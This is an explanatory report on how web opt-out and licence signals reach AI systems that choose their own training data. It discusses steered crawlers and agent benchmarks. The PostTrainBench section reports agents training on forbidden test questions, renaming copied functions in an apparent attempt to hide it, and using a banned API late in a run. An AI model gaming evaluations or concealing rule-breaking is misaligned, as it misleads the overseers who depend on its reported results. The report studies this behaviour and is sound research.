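# Opt-outs, Licences and AI Systems That Choose Their Own Training Data

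## How web pages become training data, and what changes when a model chooses them

Developers train language models and image generators on very large collections of text and pictures, much of which they take from public websites. Website owners, authors and artists who object to this can close a site to particular programs in a robots.txt file, reserve their rights under European copyright law, attach a licence to their work, or forbid the use in their terms of service. Most of these are opt-outs, which means that the owner has to forbid training and silence counts as permission. Under an opt-in rule, a developer would need the owner's agreement first.

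Engineers designed these tools for crawlers, programs that automatically follow links and fetch web pages. A person sets up a crawler, names it and knows what the pages are for. In a data-selecting system, a model decides which pages or data sets to collect for training, and the person in charge may learn of the choice only afterwards. Whether such a system encounters an objection depends largely on the stage between website and model at which the objection is recorded.

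### From website to training run

A web page starts out on a server, a computer that sends the page to anyone who requests it. A crawler requests the page, stores the response and follows the page's links to other pages. The best-known archive of crawled pages belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose crawler is called CCBot. Common Crawl (2025) reports collecting several billion new pages a month, out of more than a trillion it knows of.

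Dataset builders then cut such an archive down. *AI, Robots.txt* (Jiménez and Arkko, 2024) describes how software strips out menus, headers and footers and leaves plain text, because full sentences suit a language model better. Other filters remove duplicates and low-quality pages. Many builders publish the result on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where developers download it to train models. Years can pass between the crawl and the training, and the people who crawl the pages often have no dealings with the people who train the model.

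The consent mechanisms act at different points on this route.

| Mechanism | What it is | When a collector meets it | What happens to it in a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A text file listing crawlers by name and the paths closed to them | Before requesting a page | Stays behind on the site |
| Page tags (noai, noimageai, noarchive) | Short labels in the code of a page | After fetching the page | Survive in a raw archive, vanish from plain text |
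| Header tags (X-Robots-Tag) | The same labels, which the server sends along with a page or image | On receiving the response | Survive in a raw archive, vanish from plain text |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | A yes-or-no reservation against text and data mining, as a site-wide file, a header or a page tag | Before the request (file) or with the page (header, tag) | The file stays behind; header and tag fare like the labels above |
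| Terms of service | Conditions in ordinary prose | Whenever somebody reads them | Stay behind on the site |
| Image metadata | A "data mining" field inside the image file | On opening the file | Travels with the image unless somebody strips it |
| Licence | A permission with conditions, attached to a work or a data set | On choosing or downloading the work | Survives if each person who copies the work repeats it |

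Text and data mining (the "TDM" in the protocol's name) is the automated analysis of digital content. EU copyright law permits it under conditions and lets owners reserve their rights against it. Most of the definitions above come from *Generative AI Opt-Out Best Practice Recommendations* (2025), guidance for publishers from IPTC, the news media's technical standards body. For terms of service, IPTC suggests a visible sentence reserving all rights, "including for text and data mining, AI training, and similar technologies".

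Whether an owner puts a reservation in a separate file or in a page tag affects how easily it can be found later, though the two may look the same to the owner. Xue (2024), in *Balancing Discovery and Privacy*, explained that Common Crawl's archive files keep the headers and the page's own code, so anyone who uses the archive can still look for a reservation there. Common Crawl had no way at that time to detect reservations in separate files. Few publishers use both methods. In IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running survey of about 500 publishers, only 4% of the sites that block OpenAI's training crawler also have the TDM Reservation Protocol's file. There is no agreed standard yet for making or detecting reservations, and IPTC added two more protocols when it revised its guidance in March 2026.

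### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The oldest of these signals is also the most common. Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994, when eager crawlers were overloading small servers, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal version as RFC 9309 in 2022. A photographer who wants to keep her pictures out of AI training might write this:

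```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/
Allow: /clients/samples/
```

A user agent is the name a program sends to a website when it requests a page. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data. The file has two groups, each with one or more user-agent lines followed by rules for the programs they name.

*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, specifies how a crawler should read a site's robots.txt file. The crawler fetches the file from the top level of the site and looks for the group of rules under its own name, ignoring capitals. On this site, GPTBot matches the first group, where "Disallow: /" closes the whole site because every path begins with a slash. A crawler that doesn't find its name follows the group marked with an asterisk. Here, that group closes the clients folder except for the samples inside it, which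 stay open because the longest matching rule applies. If an Allow and a Disallow rule are equivalent, Allow takes precedence, and if no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

If the server reports that no robots.txt exists, the crawler may take anything on the site, but if the server breaks down, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed. A crawler may keep a copy of the file but should not rely on it for more than 24 hours, so a change to the file should apply to future visits within about a day.

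The protocol does not enforce these rules. The specification says they "are not a form of access authorization" and advises owners who need real control to use something like a password. Each crawler also chooses which name to look for in the rules. Publishers can also block crawlers with a firewall, as IPTC recommends, but such a firewall also relies on lists of known names and network addresses. A crawler can easily use another's name. Common Crawl's *CCBot* page warns that other crawlers pass themselves off as CCBot, and lists the network addresses by which a site can recognise the real one.

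### Four degrees of model choice

Models can take over more or less of the collecting. In the most limited case, people have already gathered a pool of documents, and the model only decides which to keep. In *AutoData*, a 2026 system of this kind, an agent (a language model that works in steps with tools) writes small programs that score the documents and select some of them. Each selection is used to train a small test model, and the agent uses that model's score to write a better program. *AutoData* (2026) describes its aim as replacing a fixed, hand-made filter with a search over possible filters. The process sends no requests to websites, so it doesn't change whether the documents were collected with consent.

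*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) also confines its agents to two existing public data sets of images with text, which it uses under their original licences. It recommends that a person or a program review what an agent has picked, including for licence compliance, before anyone trains on it.

A model can also steer a crawler. Craw4LLM, for example, orders the links it finds by how useful each page is likely to be for training a language model. A person still launches the crawler and can give it a name, so site owners can use robots.txt to restrict it, provided the developer has programmed it to check that file. The model affects which permitted pages the crawler fetches first.

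When an agent looks for data to complete one task, the model also chooses the source. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), the task is to improve a language model in several subject areas at once, using only data from the Hugging Face Hub, a sharing site. The agent selects data sets, or parts of them, downloads them, inspects the entries and adds those it wants to a pool. It then trains the language model on the pool, tests the result, rewrites its own principles for choosing data and starts another round. An agent with a browser and a search engine could run the same loop on the open web.

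The furthest degree is a standing system that repeatedly finds sources, builds data sets from them and releases the results. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (2026) reports one that published fourteen data sets from public sources within 81.53 hours. Separate agents then used twelve of them for modelling experiments. Because others can train on what such a system publishes, a poor choice can affect them as well as the person who ran it.

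*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for the autonomy of "data agents", modelled on the levels of driving automation. At L0 people do everything. An L1 system answers questions, and an L2 system uses tools inside a human-designed process. At L3 the system designs the process under human supervision. At L4, without supervision, it looks for problems worth solving, and at L5 it invents new methods. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the most advanced research systems "Proto-L3".

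On this scale, filtering a pool and steering a crawler mostly belong at L2. The agent with a single task is closer to L3, and a data-set factory that finds its own sources partly resembles L4. The fit is loose because the levels rank how much of the work the operator has handed over, while website owners care about where the data comes from. Opt-outs are relevant to an L2 agent with web access but not to an L3 agent that uses only its own company's database.

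### One photographer and four collectors

Suppose the photographer puts the robots.txt file above on her portfolio site, and four collectors try to collect her pictures by different routes. The outcome for each collector is a deduction from the published rules and the collectors' own documentation, and nobody has tested it.

The file works as intended for GPTBot. OpenAI states that GPTBot crawls content that may be used in training, and that a Disallow line for it marks a site's content as not for training. GPTBot therefore does not crawl the photographer's portfolio. OpenAI's search crawler has a separate name and setting, so it may still visit. Other companies' training crawlers may visit too, because the photographer has not listed them and the asterisk group leaves the portfolio open. To block them all by name, she would have to know every name. Publishers also seem to leave many crawlers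 unblocked. IPTC tracks 63 AI user agents and finds that 38.1% of sites block GPTBot, only 13.4% block DeepSeekBot, and half block none of the 63.

The second collector is a developer who uses an older Common Crawl archive. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, honours robots.txt, according to Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*. The site owner's block therefore prevents new copies, but any copy CCBot made three years ago remains. Skrenta, who directs the organisation, writes that nobody can edit the archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. A reporter for The Atlantic checked the files' modification dates and found no content file that appeared to have changed since 2016, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled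 content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The Atlantic and Common Crawl agree that the old copies are still there but disagree about whether Common Crawl misled publishers. In 2026, US news publishers demanded that Common Crawl delete the archive, according to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*.

An archived web page mostly holds text, including the captions of photographs and the addresses of the image files. Builders of image data sets extract these pairs, and a later user downloads the pictures from the photographer's server. Her signals could still take effect during that download, but it comes from a tool such as img2dataset, which her file does not name and which only 12.6% of the publishers in IPTC's survey block.

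An agent might instead visit the site with an ordinary browser and that browser's usual user agent. Its request names neither GPTBot nor CCBot, so if it consults robots.txt, it falls under the asterisk group, for which the portfolio is open, and it can take every picture while obeying the file. Whether it should consult the file is disputed. RFC 9309 describes crawlers simply as automated clients, which would seem to cover an agent. But OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, its program for fetching pages during a conversation, because a user initiates the visit. Anthropic, according to Search Engine Journal, has all its bots respect the file. A site can recognise ChatGPT-User by name, but the browsing agent would appear in the photographer's server log as one more visitor, and Jiménez and Arkko observe that agents browse more like people than like crawlers.

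The last collector is an agent that finds a data set of photographs, including the photographer's, on a sharing site and downloads it. The agent sends no request to her server, so it never encounters the robots.txt file, the headers or the firewall. It does see the licence the uploader declared for the whole collection. Her own terms could reach it only through metadata inside the image files. IPTC's data mining field has a value for this case, "Prohibited for Generative AI/ML training". This works if the photographer filled in the field, nobody removed it along the way, and the agent checks for it.

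### What the signals take for granted

The first route fails least because it meets four conditions that the designers of these signals could once assume. One is that the collector has a name. Hardie (2024), in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, points out that a site manager has to identify each crawler's intent and then write rules for it by name. Transparency schemes for AI developers rely on the same assumption. The disclosure criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) include "the crawler name and opt-out protocol" for developers who crawl the web and, for existing public data sets, the five largest sources. An agent that gathered a few thousand pictures through a browser would have no crawler to name, and a small data set that it downloaded would probably not be among the five largest.

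The signals also work only if somebody knows, when a page is collected, what it will be used for. Even before agents, that was not always the case. Google trained models on pages it had crawled for search, and sites that had welcomed the search engine found, as Hardie puts it, that they had been opted in to training as well. Google then offered a separate name, Google-Extended, for refusing AI uses, and six months later about 10% of the top thousand websites were using it. Common Crawl collects pages for everyone, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, to avoid AI training also disappears from the data of researchers and of people building search indexes, as Xue warned site owners. With an agent, the purpose can change after the fetch. The agent may open a page to answer a question and decide a minute later that the page would make a good training example.

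A crawler checks robots.txt before it requests a page, so the owner's wishes on that day determine whether it may take the page. Jiménez and Arkko note that later policy changes are hard to take into account, especially because training data collections and large models stay in use for a long time. An agent that picks a ready-made data set doesn't check with the owners before downloading it. The closest it can come is to compare the data set with a current list of refusals first. Common Crawl began publishing such a list in September 2025, containing the legal opt-out requests it had received, after finding that many users of its archive did not know about them, but a person or an agent still has to think of consulting it.

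Finally, an opt-out can bind later users only if its terms are passed on with the data, and most terms stay on the website. Hardie traces this to a mismatch in robots.txt, which attaches rules to folders even though rights attach to the work, wherever it is. His example is NASA's website, where no folder rule can capture the different conditions for reusing images. Most of the agency's own images are free of copyright in the United States, but the site also hosts pictures that belong to others, and pictures of identifiable people, which need extra steps before reuse.

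If the photographer sells a picture to a magazine, the magazine's robots.txt governs the copy on the magazine's site, and the magazine may not object to AI training. If the picture then turns up in a training set, it would be hard or impossible, according to Hardie, for her to establish whether a crawler ignored her refusal or found a copy somewhere without one.

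## Craw4LLM: a crawler steered by what helps a model learn

Dataset builders often discard more than 90% of crawled pages because the text is too poor to train on. A crawler that recognised the useful pages could collect fewer. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) describes such a crawler for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text.

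Conventional crawlers use links to decide which pages to visit next. Common Crawl favours sites with high harmonic centrality, meaning that a visitor can reach them from other sites in few clicks. PageRank, an older measure, favours pages that well-linked pages link to. Yu and colleagues compared the number of links to a page with an estimate of its value for training and found hardly any relation between the two. Craw4LLM therefore ranks pages by their estimated training value.

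### From seed pages to the next fetch

The estimate comes from DCLM fastText, a small classifier that reads a page's text and returns a score. Its developers trained it to tell high-quality reference texts from ordinary web pages, and dataset builders normally run it after a crawl, as a filter. Yu and colleagues moved it inside the crawler, which works like this:

1. The crawler fetches a set of seed pages (10,000 random ones in the experiment) and adds them to its collection.
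2. It extracts the links from those pages and drops any it has met before.
3. It fetches each newly linked page, and the classifier scores the text.
4. It puts the links in a queue, with the highest scores at the front.
5. It takes the first 10,000 links from the queue, adds those pages to the collection and goes back to step 2, until it has 20 million pages.

A low-scoring page waits in the queue, perhaps until the crawl ends, and the crawler does not follow its links in the meantime. This works only if good pages tend to link to other good pages. Yu and colleagues found that a page's score correlates with the average score of the pages one and two links away.

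### The simulated crawl

Yu and colleagues ran the experiment on a stored copy of the web, so Craw4LLM "fetched" pages by reading them from a disk. It sent no requests to live sites and encountered no live opt-outs. It also had no politeness policy, which a real crawler uses to limit its load on each server.

The stored copy was the English part of ClueWeb22-A, about 900 million pages. Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues (*ClueWeb22*, 2022) drew the collection from a commercial search engine's index, preferring pages that searchers were likely to click on and filtering out spam and adult content. A company had therefore already crawled every page that Craw4LLM could choose, and sites that had kept the search engine out were presumably missing.

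Yu and colleagues compared Craw4LLM with two other crawlers, one that ranks pages by the number of links to them and one that ranks them at random. These two could also collect more than 20 million pages, from which the same classifier picked the best 20 million. An "oracle" run, which served as an upper bound, drew its pages from the top-scoring 10% of the whole index. The team then used each set of pages to train a model with 411 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 32.9 billion tokens (word fragments). The scores below are averages over 23 tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge.

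| Crawler | Pages collected | Score as a share of the oracle's |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by links | 20 million | 69.5% |
| Random | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Ranked by links | 40 million | 83.3% |
| Random | 40 million | 87.7% |
| Craw4LLM | 20 million | 95.3% |

With 80 million pages, the link-based crawler still did not match the performance Craw4LLM reached with 20 million. Yu and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that it would need 96 million. The paper's main result, that Craw4LLM achieves the same performance with 21% of the URLs, therefore depends on a projected figure. It also depends on a single training run per method, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary by chance.

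The 21% also counts only the pages that Craw4LLM kept. Including every page the crawler visited for scoring raises the share to 48%, or about 46 million pages.

### Where a consent check would go

The scoring formula in *Craw4LLM* shows what the classifier has to see:

score(link) = classifier(text of the fetched page)

The classifier needs the page's text, so the crawler must fetch a page before deciding whether to select it, and robots.txt governs the fetch. Ostendorff (2026) likewise observes that crawlers of this type "must fetch, extract, and classify every candidate page" in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a follow-up from the Common Crawl Foundation. On the live web, Craw4LLM would have requested about 46 million pages to keep 20 million. The owners of the other 26 million would have served pages that the crawler then left in its queue.

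A robots.txt check would therefore have to come between steps 2 and 3, when the crawler has found a link but not yet followed it. If the crawler checked only when it took a link from the front of the queue, it would already have downloaded the page. If the refusal was in a header tag or page tag, the crawler would have to drop the page after downloading it and before adding it to the collection.

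The check adds little work when a crawler takes many pages from one site, because it needs to fetch robots.txt only once a day from each host (a site or a section of one with its own address). If the crawler takes 8,000 pages from a host in a day, the check adds one request to those 8,000, but if it takes only one page, the check doubles the number of requests. The crawler also loses the links on any page it may not open. Since good pages tend to link to each other, a crawler barred from one valuable site could miss others that allow crawling.

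The developer must also decide whether the crawler should obey only the rules that apply to its own name, or also treat a refusal of any well-known AI crawler as a refusal of itself.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how a strict opt-out rule affects a model's performance. From FineWeb-Edu, a training set of educational web pages, they removed the pages of sites that refused any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. Models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 42.8% on ten general tests after training on the reduced set, against 42.5% on the full one. Excluding 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference. The models did get somewhat worse at handling facts from tables and lists and deliberately misleading claims, and in a separate experiment, training on medical pages from refusing sites improved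 medical knowledge. Respecting opt-outs therefore seems to have little effect on a general model's performance, at least at this size and with the refusals of early 2025.

A crawler can also choose pages before it fetches them. A real crawler cannot read a page it has not downloaded, so Pezzuti, MacAvaney and Tonellotto (2025), in *Neural Prioritisation for Web Crawling*, give each new link the score of the page where the crawler found it. In their simulation for a search engine, crawlers of this kind found up to 149% more relevant pages than one that took links in order of discovery. Such a crawler would need to check robots.txt only for the links it had chosen, and would not request low-ranked pages. Nobody has reported how well this method works for training data.

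### Fewer fetches, but from more reluctant sites

A crawler that looks for valuable text may end up on the sites that object most. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, found that 26.5% of the largest domains in three training corpora restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt, against 3.4% of a random sample. If a crawl draws a share *p* of its sites from the top group and the rest from the wider web, the share of its sites with restrictions is

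0.265 × *p* + 0.034 × (1 − *p*)

If an ordinary crawl draws 10% of its sites from the top group, it meets restrictions on about 5.7% of all the sites it visits. A steered crawl that draws 60% from that group meets them on about 17.3%, three times as often. The 10% and 60% are assumptions for illustration, and nobody has measured either figure for Craw4LLM.

The saving in fetches counteracts this. Suppose that restrictions affect pages in the same proportion as sites. About 5.5 million of the link-based crawler's 96 million fetches would then be from restricting sites, compared with about 8 million of Craw4LLM's 46 million. Total requests would fall by about half, but restricting sites would receive nearly 50% more, unless the crawler obeyed their restrictions. On these figures, Craw4LLM would make more fetches from restricting sites than the link-based crawler if it drew more than about 37%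 of its sites from the top group.

It is uncertain whether real steered crawls lean that way. The top group in the audit consists of the domains with the most text, and a classifier might select others. Among news sites, though, the better sources do refuse AI crawlers more often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. Ostendorff estimated that one Common Crawl archive had left out 58 million high-quality pages at known addresses, and the hosts he could categorise were mostly news publishers and scholarly repositories.

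But his estimate used a different filter, and Craw4LLM's classifier mostly rated different hosts as good. The 8% that Fan and colleagues removed from FineWeb-Edu also looks small for a collection that a model had selected for quality. That figure probably understates the problem, because Common Crawl had already skipped any site that refused its crawler at the time.

Some designs concentrate the load further. Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each host and then crawling the best hosts in full. In his simulations, this gave up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. The crawler would stop after three requests to a host with poor text, but might copy the whole site of a good one. But the design suits a consent check, because the crawler could read each host's robots.txt once, before fetching the first sample page.

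### Data Scout and InSTA on live websites

*Craw4LLM* leaves open how a steered crawler would treat real objections, but two other systems have worked on live sites. *Data Scout* (Garg, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that builds training sets on one subject. For mathematics, a language model split the subject into 405 subtopics and wrote 4,816 search queries. The system ran these on Google, sampled up to 500 pages from each of 10,000 promising hosts, and then crawled the best 1,146, taking at most 50,000 pages from each. It collected 9.56 million pages. Of the pages it scored, 21.9% were good mathematical text, compared with 0.31% in a general web sample.

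Garg and colleagues report that every crawl obeyed robots.txt. Before crawling, the system also used a language model to label the domains, so that it could drop social media and "copyright-heavy" sites, such as major news outlets and scholarly publishers. The model received only the domain names, not the sites' terms, so the system could exclude a publisher that welcomes AI training or include a small site whose terms forbid it.

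IBM's crawler could also obey robots.txt and still collect pages whose owners had blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, because a rule that names only CCBot would not stop it. In a sample of 1,000 collected pages, 63.2% were missing from Common Crawl. Garg and colleagues attribute most of this to Common Crawl's shallow visits, but they also name sites that block CCBot as a reason its archive lacks useful pages. Their breakdown of the missing pages does not separately count those closed to CCBot.

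InSTA collects examples of how to use websites to train better agents. In *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025), a language model screened the addresses of a million well-linked sites, rejecting 85% and writing a task for each of the others, such as finding the price of a monitor. An agent then tried the tasks on the remaining 150,000 live sites through an ordinary browser. A language model judged the results and rated success as certain in 16.7% of cases. Further filtering left 7,463 recordings. Adding most of them to human demonstrations more than doubled the agents' accuracy on a varied set of unfamiliar sites.

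The model was instructed to skip harmful or adult sites, sites that require an account, and addresses not meant for human visitors. The instructions do not mention robots.txt, terms of service or copyright. The accompanying worked examples include tasks for The Guardian, JSTOR and Springer, the sort of publisher that Data Scout's filter is meant to exclude.

Trabucco and colleagues took care not to burden the sites. They allowed one task and at most ten actions per site, which took about 30 seconds on average, and told the model to avoid tasks that would change anything there. They released the agents' actions without the pages' source code. They also discarded recordings in which a site had blocked the agent or shown it a captcha. This kept the most resistant sites out of the training data, but they did it to select good examples, and only after the agent had visited.

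They propose a new permissions file, "agents.txt", in which owners could close pages to agents, limit the number of interactions, hide parts of a page or direct agents to a practice copy of the site. None of these controls would let an owner admit an agent doing a task for its user but refuse one whose visit will become training data.

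## PostTrainBench: what agents do when they may pick any training data

Craw4LLM, Data Scout and InSTA collected pages by procedures their developers had set in advance. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) instead let agents use any data and any method to improve a language model, subject to a few rules, and then checked whether the agents had followed them. The rules protected the experiment, not the people whose work the agents downloaded, so the results bear on consent only indirectly. They do show how agents treat an explicit limit on training data when breaking it would raise their score.

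### The task and its rules

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. In each PostTrainBench run, an agent received a small base model, a target benchmark (a standard test), one H100 processor, internet access and ten hours, but no training data or starter code. The agent had to find or write the data, train the model and submit it. Rank and colleagues then scored the submitted model on the benchmark's test questions.

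PostTrainBench uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks. Two benchmarks test mathematics, and the others test science, programming, the use of software tools, creative writing and medical advice. Leading agents attempted each of the 28 pairings of model and benchmark three times, for a total of 84 runs per agent.

The instructions gave the agents "complete freedom" over data sources and training methods, but forbade training on the benchmark's test questions or answers, changing the scoring program, and starting from any model other than the one supplied. Without the last rule, an agent could have used the finished version of its base model, which the same company also publishes. The agents were also told never to ask a person for feedback, so an agent unsure about a data set had to decide alone.

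After each run, a second agent, built on GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code and judged whether the run had used test data or a forbidden model. If it decided that the run had, the run received only the base model's score. The instructions for the agents being tested did not mention this audit. The judge was told to disallow cases in which nobody could determine whether the training data overlapped with the test, but also to weigh the arguments on both sides. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may have wrongly flagged some runs and missed some breaches.

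### Where the agents found their data

The agents mostly used open data sets that others had published, such as collections of example tool calls and MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, training a model on examples of good answers. They rarely tried other training methods and put their effort into revising the data and the training settings.

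Rank and colleagues describe one run in detail, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained a base model for HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The agent searched the web for a known set of programming examples and assembled 203,178 of them. To keep out HumanEval's own problems, it wrote a filter that rejected any example defining a function with one of more than 70 listed names. The first training attempt ran out of time, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and later settled on 30,000. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, the base model's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. The agent's model calls had cost $4.62.

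In that run, the agent wrote a filter to enforce a written rule without being told to write one. It could do this because it knew which problems to exclude. A similar filter for consent would need a list of the works or websites whose owners object, and the task didn't supply one.

The agents mostly used ready-made data sets. The main consent signal available to them for these was the licence listed on each data set's page, and that licence may be wrong. Rank and colleagues did not examine whether the agents read these licences.

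The agents' data improved the models. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the companies' own finished models. In the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reaches 27.9%. An agent could also outperform a company's own training on a single narrow skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's base models to 89% on BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools, while Google's own finished version scored 67%.

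### How test questions got into the training data

The agents' notes showed that they understood the rules. In one run, a Claude agent considered using the finished version of a model, reread its instructions and went back to the base version. GPT models wrote reminders to avoid "test contamination", meaning test questions in the training data.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max nevertheless trained repeatedly on BFCL's test questions, with three of the four base models and across 12 BFCL runs in total. The questions are on Hugging Face in a subset labelled "train", and the agent often failed to recognise that this subset held the evaluation data. Rank and colleagues class this as reward hacking, their term for raising a score by means other than improving the model's abilities. It looks more like a mistake about a label, and an agent trying to respect a licence could make the same kind of mistake.

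When Rank and colleagues added more agents, their audit produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. The test material entered the training data in four ways.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Loading the test itself | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code that the aim was to "overfit" |
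| Copying questions into a script | Claude Opus 4.6 pasted in BFCL questions with their correct answers and labelled them as exact copies |
| Writing examples to fit the test | Kimi K2.5 read the medical benchmark's marking criteria and wrote training examples to match |
| Using a data set that already contains test material | Claude Opus 4.6 loaded CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, which includes problems derived from HumanEval |

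Some of these breaches were probably deliberate. In one case, Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of copied functions but left their logic and tests unchanged, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying. The use of CodeFeedback, however, may have been innocent, since an agent can download a data set without knowing that part of it came from a test.

Professional developers also find benchmark material in their training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's language models, describes a search of the models' post-training data for material from 30 benchmarks. The developers removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data, that matched questions from 22 of the benchmarks. Searching for identical text would not have been enough, because the examples included paraphrases and other derived versions of the questions.

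An article whose owner objects to training can enter a training set the same way, if somebody has quoted or paraphrased it in a data set that an agent later downloads. NVIDIA's developers could compare their data with the test questions, but such an article would be harder to find because nobody has a complete collection of the works whose owners object.

The number of flags also varied greatly between tasks. Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags were for HumanEval, which it attempted 12 times. If each flag represents a different run, the agent broke the rule in two thirds of its HumanEval runs and in about 6% of the others. An agent's good record on one kind of task would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves on another.

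Rank and colleagues' results give limited support to the correlation they see between capability and rule-breaking. They base it on the highest-scoring agent, which also broke the rules most often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 broke the rules with scores less than half as high. All these agents date from spring 2026 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

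### The API ban

Some of the benchmarks, such as the one for creative writing, need a language model to grade the answers. Rank and colleagues therefore gave the agents a key to OpenAI's API, the paid connection through which programs use its models. An agent could also use the key to have a stronger model write its training data, so the researchers added a notice to the scoring script that forbade using the API for anything but grading. The notice made the practice much rarer, but they found one run in which an agent first obeyed the rule and later broke it.

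The agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, was training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for creative writing. About two and a half hours into the run, it noted that it was not allowed to generate data with the API and chose filtered open data sets instead. Over the next few hours, several rounds of training failed, and the model produced garbled text. At about hour seven, with roughly three hours left, the agent considered making a small multilingual creative-writing data set of 200 to 500 prompts and responses. It then ran a program that requested them from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, and did not mention the ban again.

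Rank and colleagues think the ban had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the text a model can take into account at a given moment. The context has a maximum length, so during a long session the software around the model condenses older material to make room, and a single line from a script can easily get lost.

The explanation is plausible, but one run cannot confirm it. After hours of failure, with time running short, the agent might have used the API even if the ban had still been visible. Researchers could test this by repeating the task many times and keeping the notice visible throughout in half of the runs.

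Forgetting also cannot explain all the contamination. The rule against test data was in the agents' opening instructions, not in a script they read along the way, and an agent that disguises copied functions presumably remembers that copying is forbidden. Repeating a rule may help only those agents that have lost track of it.

### From task rules to owners' wishes

The breaches show that agents sometimes break a limit that the person in charge has set in plain words. They don't show that agents ignore data owners' wishes, because Rank and colleagues did not ask the agents to follow licences, robots.txt files or any other statement by owners. We can only infer whether agents would treat a site owner's limits better or worse.

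There are several reasons to expect worse. An agent whose instructions don't mention consent has little reason to look for an objection, and missing one doesn't lower its score. Any objection it does find will probably be in a file or on a page that it reads in passing, much as the API ban was in the scoring script. It might read a site's terms in the first hour, save some articles and decide in the sixth hour to train on them. By then the terms may have left its context, and the saved articles may not include them. An agent that has learned to ignore instructions planted in web pages, a common defence against attackers, might also ignore an owner's request.

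A long run also gives an agent many chances to slip. If it overlooks an objection with probability *p* at each download, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in *n* downloads is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an assumed error rate of 1% and 50 downloads from sources that object, the chance of at least one error is about 39%. A careful check at the start of the run would change this only if the agent applied the result to every later download.

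On the other hand, an agent would usually have less to gain from breaking a consent rule than from training on test questions, which are about the most useful data for raising a test score. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can often replace a refused web page with another page on the same subject. Their medical experiment suggests the opposite for medical pages, so an agent working on a medical benchmark would have more reason to take refused pages.

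Explicit rules also had some effect in PostTrainBench. The notice about the API made misuse much less common, and six out of seven Opus 4.6 runs received no contamination flag. Telling an agent to use only data sets whose licences permit training would probably prevent many breaches, though not all. Written warnings can have little effect when a shortcut is tempting. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found that telling agents not to cheat reduced their use of planted shortcuts by only about 6 percentage points.

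A direct test could keep PostTrainBench's task and add a choice between data sets of similar quality, some with licences that forbid training. The researchers could state the rule in the opening instructions, repeat it before each download, or leave it only on the data sets' pages. If agents took forbidden data only in the last case, they had probably not looked for the rule. If they also took it when the rule appeared only at the start, but not when it appeared before each download, they had probably lost track of the rule. If they took forbidden data in every case, the operator could not rely on instructions to keep them from using it.

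### Checks that do not depend on the agent's memory

An operator can also move a rule out of the instructions and into a program that the agent cannot change. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* does this for contamination. In its benchmark, Curation-Bench, an agent repeatedly selects examples from a fixed pool, and a separate program trains a model on each selection. That program first compares the selection with the test questions and answers. If it finds exact matches or long overlapping passages, it returns the selection to the agent instead of training on it. The check still works if the agent has forgotten the rule, although it could miss a paraphrase.

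Curation-Bench has no such check for licences, and the paper leaves them to the review it recommends before anyone trains on an agent's selection. The reviewer could use the agent's script, the list of chosen examples, the audit result and the agent's notes, which Curation-Bench stores for every selection. The researchers publish the lists rather than copies of the data, so the original licences still apply, and anyone who later found a problem could trace and withdraw a particular selection.

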